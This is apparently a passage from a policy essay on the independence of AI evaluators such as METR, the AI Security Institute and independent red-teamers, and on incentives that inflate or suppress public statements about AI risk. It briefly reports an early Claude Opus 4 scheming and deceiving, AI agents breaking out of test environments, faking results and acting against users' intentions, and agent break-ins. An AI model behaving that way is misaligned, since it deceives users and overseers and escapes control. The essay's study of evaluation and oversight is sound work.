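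Two months earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for much more openness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she said that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust them on difficult scientific judgements. She argued that evaluators should publish enough for other people to reach their own conclusions. She thought this would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring evaluators who were too friendly.

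Her argument is the best answer to the worry that evaluators will soften their reports, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the evidence is public, readers can notice when a report is milder than its evidence. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, although METR hadn't published the prompts it used. The November report fell well short of it, and METR had no power to fix that.

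In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and found that the company's reasons, on balance, justified what it had cut from the public version (METR, 2025). An evaluator can check redactions well when someone else wrote the document. When a lab redacts the evaluator's own report, a third party would have to check the redactions, perhaps a government institute that could read both versions.

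### METR's safeguards and their limits

METR refuses money from labs and their employees. It also has a policy of trying to remove conflicts of interest and disclosing any that remain in the reports they affect. These rules deal with money. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR discloses a tie that it can't remove.

The free tokens that METR accepts from labs are a smaller problem than its need for their permission to test unreleased models, because it could probably pay for its evaluations if it had to, but it can't buy permission. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, and it checked 385 runs on its two longer sets of tasks for cheating. If every one of those runs had used the full allowance, the total would have been about 12 billion tokens, or about $123,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. METR also uses free tokens for its other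 research, so the full amount must be higher, but it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of that standard, but the operational part is harder to meet. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the October arrangement gave six METR staff roughly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But people who work in a company's office on its computers need its cooperation every day, even if they could find other work without it.

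The six visitors will also spend their days with Anthropic's staff. Miles Brundage thought this kind of contact made it hard to be impartial about OpenAI. The visitors are probably less exposed to this than employees are, because they still have colleagues and managers elsewhere. METR could reduce the risk further by rotating them and having people who have never worked in the building review their drafts.

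METR also limits what its staff may say. Under a confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, staff shouldn't use non-public information to comment on labs, and should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has anything close to a certain capability. They should also avoid confirming that METR has not had access to a model, because that would help people guess which models it has tested. They may make specific points based on public facts, for example that a lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends.

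There is a sensible reason for these rules. If someone who has seen four labs' unreleased models says that none of the models can do a particular task, she has given away a secret about all four labs. But the rules also make the people best able to tell a journalist which lab is the most careless among the least free to do so. If a METR employee declines to answer, that isn't evidence that she thinks well or badly of any lab. An evaluator would need many of these rules even if labs never used the informal power over critics that Beth Barnes described.

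None of this limits what METR's staff say about AI in general. Cotra's essay, for example, discussed the possibility of AI systems overpowering humanity.

### Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute and uninvited testers

Labs themselves have sometimes published other evaluators' harsh findings. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive the people using them, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It advised Anthropic not to release that version, because the model schemed and deceived too readily. The public learned of this from the document Anthropic published with the finished model. Apollo's access didn't stop it from giving unwelcome advice. But a lab that reports an evaluator's findings in its own document chooses what to include and can present a problem together with its solution. It is also easier for a lab to publish a bad result about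 a version it never released.

A lab would think harder before shutting out Britain's AI Security Institute than a nonprofit, because the Institute has a government's authority behind it. But when the government set it up in 2023, it relied on labs to cooperate voluntarily and gave the Institute no legal power to demand their models. The government also has other interests, because it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. Anthropic praised its partnership with the Institute in the same letter in which it refused to give Parliament the METR evidence. A lab can evidently cooperate with one part of a state while refusing another, as long as neither can compel it. The Institute also helps fund METR, so the reassurance the two provide isn't wholly independent.

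Independent researchers have the least protection. They usually test models through ordinary customer accounts, and labs' terms of use generally forbid users from trying to get round a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to do. A lab can close the account of someone who tries, often without knowing whether that person is a researcher or a criminal. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would reproduce images very close to frames from films. He opened a new account to continue, and the company banned him again.

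That dispute was about copyright, but a safety researcher faces the same risk. She has no partnership to preserve, so she can be blunt about what she has already found. But if losing her account would end a year's research, she may choose a next project that the lab is unlikely to notice.

### Access by right

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for independent researchers. Labs would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules about disclosing what they find. Labs would also protect these researchers' accounts, for instance by letting universities or other trusted bodies decide who counts as a genuine researcher. Many software companies already make similar promises to people who report security flaws.

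A safe harbour would be a small burden on labs, and it would remove the most arbitrary threat to researchers. Protection from account closure matters more than protection from lawsuits, because a lab can close an account far more easily than it can win a lawsuit. Someone other than the lab would have to decide doubtful cases, or the researchers most likely to embarrass the lab would remain the least certain of protection. But a safe harbour protects only people who already have access, so it would not help METR study unreleased models and internal incidents.

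AEF-1, a voluntary standard that METR staff helped to develop, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including independence and access. A common standard helps because one evaluator has little bargaining power. If only METR refuses to let companies withdraw silently, a lab can go to another evaluator that allows it, but if every respected evaluator refuses, the lab has to accept the condition or explain why it has no respected evaluator. A lab could still avoid the standard by using a consulting firm that ignores it but whose name impresses the public.

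Embedding evaluators, as Anthropic has done, provides far more information than testing a finished model. If the arrangement became permanent, it could also weaken the argument's first premise, since METR wouldn't need to win permission for each new model. For now, it is one company's voluntary arrangement. Anthropic could weaken the threat of withdrawal by promising a fixed term, with public notice and reasons if it ended the arrangement early. METR would then know that Anthropic couldn't quietly cut short its access in response to criticism.

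California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. A lab can comply by reporting that it used none, though its customers and critics can then see this. That gives labs a small reason not to exclude all evaluators, but it does much less to protect a particular evaluator that a lab wants to replace.

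After the Hugging Face incident, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. This requirement would largely remove the second premise, because a lab could no longer refuse all outside evaluators.

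Whether it also removed the pressure to be gentle would depend on who chose and paid the auditors. Accountants have a legal role in checking company accounts, but the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment still judged more kindly when they imagined that the company had hired them. An AI auditor that a lab chooses and pays would have the same reason to please it, and METR's refusal of payment would be an unusual choice rather than a normal rule. If the government assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on the labs, an auditor's next job wouldn't depend on the company it had just inspected.

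After an accident, even a regular auditor may need more access than its agreement with the lab allows. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 incidents in which major developers' AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, run the models involved and study their training data. The two experts quoted by Common Dreams proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. An evaluator working for such a body could request records that might embarrass a lab without worrying that the lab would exclude it from future testing.

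But a right of access wouldn't include a right to publish. METR had plenty of access to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, yet most of its best evidence stayed secret. Any law that opens the labs to evaluators would also need to specify who decides on redactions. If the lab decides, the evaluator can state an alarming conclusion plainly but will have to ask the public to trust it.

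## Pressures towards more alarming statements

Jobs, shares and model access could all discourage a researcher from warning about AI, but many critics think that incentives to raise alarm distort what is said about risk more. In their view, labs profit from frightening people, researchers outside the labs build careers on alarm, and the risk estimates that reach newspapers are therefore too high.

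### Does danger sell?

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture here means persuading a government to adopt rules that favour the company. A company worth $1.5 trillion could easily afford a safety audit costing $20 million a year, but the same audit could put a startup out of business. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

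Other critics think labs issue warnings to gain attention and sales. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and distract from environmental damage and exploited workers (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that in 2023 talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small, just as the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

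In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to companies that publish grim forecasts about their own products and keep building them. One of his examples is the picture of the Death Star that Sam Altman posted when OpenAI released GPT-5.

Labs make the same accusation against each other. Altman has criticised Anthropic's "fear-based marketing", according to Ratopati's *AI Companies Accused of Profiting from Fear of Technology*. The article also reports that in 2019, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei was an executive at OpenAI, the lab said it couldn't release its GPT-2 model because people might misuse it. OpenAI released it a few months later.

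Talk of danger can also help a lab hire. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*. But his resignation showed that people hired because they worry about risk can later become critics of the lab.

### What warnings cost a lab

Some facts fit the charge of regulatory capture badly. California's SB 53, for example, spares most startups. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). If he warned of extinction to get licensing, he soon gave up that goal. A cynic could answer that he wanted licensing only while OpenAI was far ahead of its rivals.

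Warnings have also drawn political attacks. Sacks attacked Anthropic in response to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes the attack as the latest stage of a frustration that had been building for months. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A company that mainly wanted favours from the administration would have done better to sound less afraid.

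On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes. A company that calls its own products dangerous makes such an order easier to justify, though nothing shows that Anthropic's warnings prompted this one.

The public may also turn against the whole industry. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*), though the polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Newport is a clearer example of warnings backfiring. He doesn't believe them, but in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* he writes that alarming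 statements by Anthropic employees were his "last straw", and he now wants someone to intervene in how the labs operate.

Some labs rarely or never mention extreme risks in their corporate communications, although every lab would do so if fear were inexpensive and effective advertising. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), found that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mentioned these risks, although its leaders often discussed them in interviews. DeepSeek and its leaders didn't discuss them at all, possibly because Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. Google was under no such restriction, and it sells much the same product as OpenAI and Anthropic.

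The commercial explanation works best for warnings that make the product look impressive. When a lab says its model is too good at hacking to release, it also tells customers that the model is very capable. Customers are much less likely to be attracted by an alignment lead saying that the lab has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely interpreted Evan Hubinger's post to that effect as either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing" before Anthropic's stock market listing. If observers can't agree whether a statement helps or hurts the company, it would be an odd choice for marketing.

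A sincere warning can still be profitable. Coxon wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt", but investors who believe him could also conclude that Anthropic's technology must be extraordinary.

### Rewards outside the labs

A researcher at a safety nonprofit may have her own reasons to sound alarmed. Donors who fear extinction will prefer to fund people who work on preventing it, publishers like frightening books, and colleagues may respect her more if she shares their fears. People who leave labs to found safety organisations then have similar incentives.

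The evidence for these rewards is weaker than the evidence for pressures inside labs. OpenAI's departure papers stated what an employee would lose by criticising the company, but nobody has produced a grant agreement that requires a researcher to give a high risk estimate. For grants and book sales, the evidence is mostly that researchers have a motive. A fair test would compare how often funders supported similar proposals from researchers who had stated different levels of risk. Even if funders favoured the more worried researchers, they may be selecting people who already held those views rather than changing what anyone says.

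There is better evidence that alarm brings attention. One post in Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. But Fortune noted that earlier resignations over safety, including Ilya Sutskever's, had nothing like the same effect. Someone seeking fame could therefore hardly count on a similar response.

The evidence on standing among peers comes mainly from a survey of people who attended a private summit on existential risk in February 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that the 59 respondents gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One commenter called the exercise an "echo chamber". He complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them memos by prominent members of the group, and then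 presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the event drew people worried about existential risk, but thought many had formed their views before seeing the memos.

If this group punished low estimates, some members gave them anyway. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and on average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI itself takes over. People who think the risk is negligible probably weren't there, and this selection effect can be very strong. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), while AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

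At universities, social pressure seems to discourage alarm. A doctoral student interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that people who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another interviewee, a lab researcher, said that academics feared losing funding. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who works on AI, traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. So a professor and a nonprofit researcher, neither with any tie to a lab, may face opposite pressures.

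### What lab leaders say themselves

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all mentioned risks of roughly 10% to 25% in interviews and kept building AI. In 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

In 2026 several AI company leaders also called for slower development. At the World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly, and Altman agreed, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). The same month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that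 "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

An Anthropic employee who puts the risk at 10% is giving a lower number than her chief executive did, though she may be referring to a worse outcome. She needs little courage to say it, as many outspoken employees have found. If ties to labs still stop researchers from saying anything, it is probably something other than estimates like this.

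One candidate is detailed criticism of her own company. Forlini quotes two journalists frustrated by Coxon's thread. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" because he gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct. Ian Krietzberg said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed only public information. Coxon may have had no misconduct to report, or confidentiality may have kept him from describing it.

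Another is a call for her own lab to stop. In the statements above, no leader proposes that their own company stop while its rivals carry on. The leaders ask for everyone to slow down, which does a lab little harm as long as the government refuses. President Trump did refuse, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix. The labs have made some sacrifices voluntarily. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. But an employee who wants her lab to close regardless of what its competitors do can't defend herself by saying that her chief executive has called for the same thing.

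### Surveys that compare employers

If jobs affect what people say about risk, surveys should show differences between employers. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran an early survey in May 2021 and published it as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would lose most of its value because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* gives the results by employer.

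Newer studies asked a wider range of people. Field (2025) surveyed doctoral students, safety researchers and machine learning paper authors for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI paper authors for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Field, Douglas and Krueger held their interviews in August and September 2025.

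| Study | Who took part | Response rate | Difference by employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | About 38% | Mean estimate of 80% at MIRI and 27.8% at other named employers |
| Field | 111 AI experts | 10% | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 to 5: safety researchers 1.57, academics 3.27, industry 3.57 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | 7.6% | Staff at firms more often said the public worries too much |
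| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers | 14% | Lab staff mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research; academics more often saw major obstacles |

None of these studies is a good comparison of lab staff with everyone else. The large gap in Bensinger's survey is between one nonprofit, MIRI, and a mixture of OpenAI, universities and other nonprofits. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and nobody named DeepMind as an employer. Field's survey included at most about ten safety researchers, and its "industry" group included engineers at any kind of company. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also included firms of any kind. Only the interviews looked specifically at frontier labs, with seven current employees and four former ones. Even a large sample can include few lab staff. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only nine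 said they worked at a frontier company.

The results suggest that people in the AI industry as a whole are no more worried than academics, but that people at frontier labs take the most dramatic scenarios more seriously. Interviewees offered several explanations. One was selection, because "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for labs. Another was inside knowledge, because lab staff have watched models improve at first hand. One former employee said that past objections had "just turned out to be false". Sceptics replied that pressure from investors gives labs an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

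Inside knowledge deserves some weight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that labs work with models weeks before release and have early training data on future models months ahead. Most expert forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were for much slower progress than lab leaders predicted when they warned of imminent superintelligence. AI has since advanced faster than the panel's median expert expected.

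People who agree about everything else can still give very different risk estimates if they disagree about how fast AI will progress. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert said 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose two researchers accept both figures and treat rapid and slow progress as the only possibilities. A lab employee who is 90% sure of rapid progress should then estimate the risk at 9.2%, while a professor who thinks rapid progress is only 20% likely should estimate it at 3.6%.

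Anonymous answers help because they remove most of the reason to misstate an estimate. If lab staff put the risk at 10% on average in public and 18% anonymously, while outsiders said 12% both ways, the eight-point gap between the lab staff's answers would be self-censorship. If their anonymous answer were lower than their public one, they would be exaggerating in public, as the marketing theory predicts. Either way, any gap between their anonymous answer and the outsiders' would have to come from selection, inside knowledge or motivated belief. Asking the same people before and after they join a lab would help isolate the effect of selection.

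Respondents have to believe in the anonymity, though. Bensinger removed names before publishing, but he could see who had said what, and he warned that respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he thought the risk was high. The wording of the questions can also deter people from answering. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to answer a large survey in 2023 because he thought many of its questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. If people who find extinction far-fetched refuse more often than others, the published average is too high.

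In Field and colleagues' anonymous interviews, lab staff said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself. They didn't sound calm, or much more frightened than their colleagues do in public. This is weak evidence against both self-censorship and exaggeration about AI in general, but only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

### Do the pressures cancel out?

Opposite pressures can leave a researcher's total risk estimate almost unchanged while distorting the beliefs behind it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of rapid progress and accepts the panel's risk figures of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, for a total of 6%. She then joins a lab and buys shares in it, which gives her an incentive to believe both that AI will soon be immensely powerful and that her company can control it. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 90% but lowers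 the risk in that case to 6%, her total is 5.6%. Her public estimate has barely changed, but she is now much more likely to think that her lab should hurry.

Opposite pressures on different people don't cancel out. If a professor avoids the subject for fear of ridicule and a nonprofit researcher exaggerates, the public hears only the researcher. Similarly, a lab leader who warns that AI might kill everyone doesn't make up for an employee who keeps quiet about a rushed safety test.
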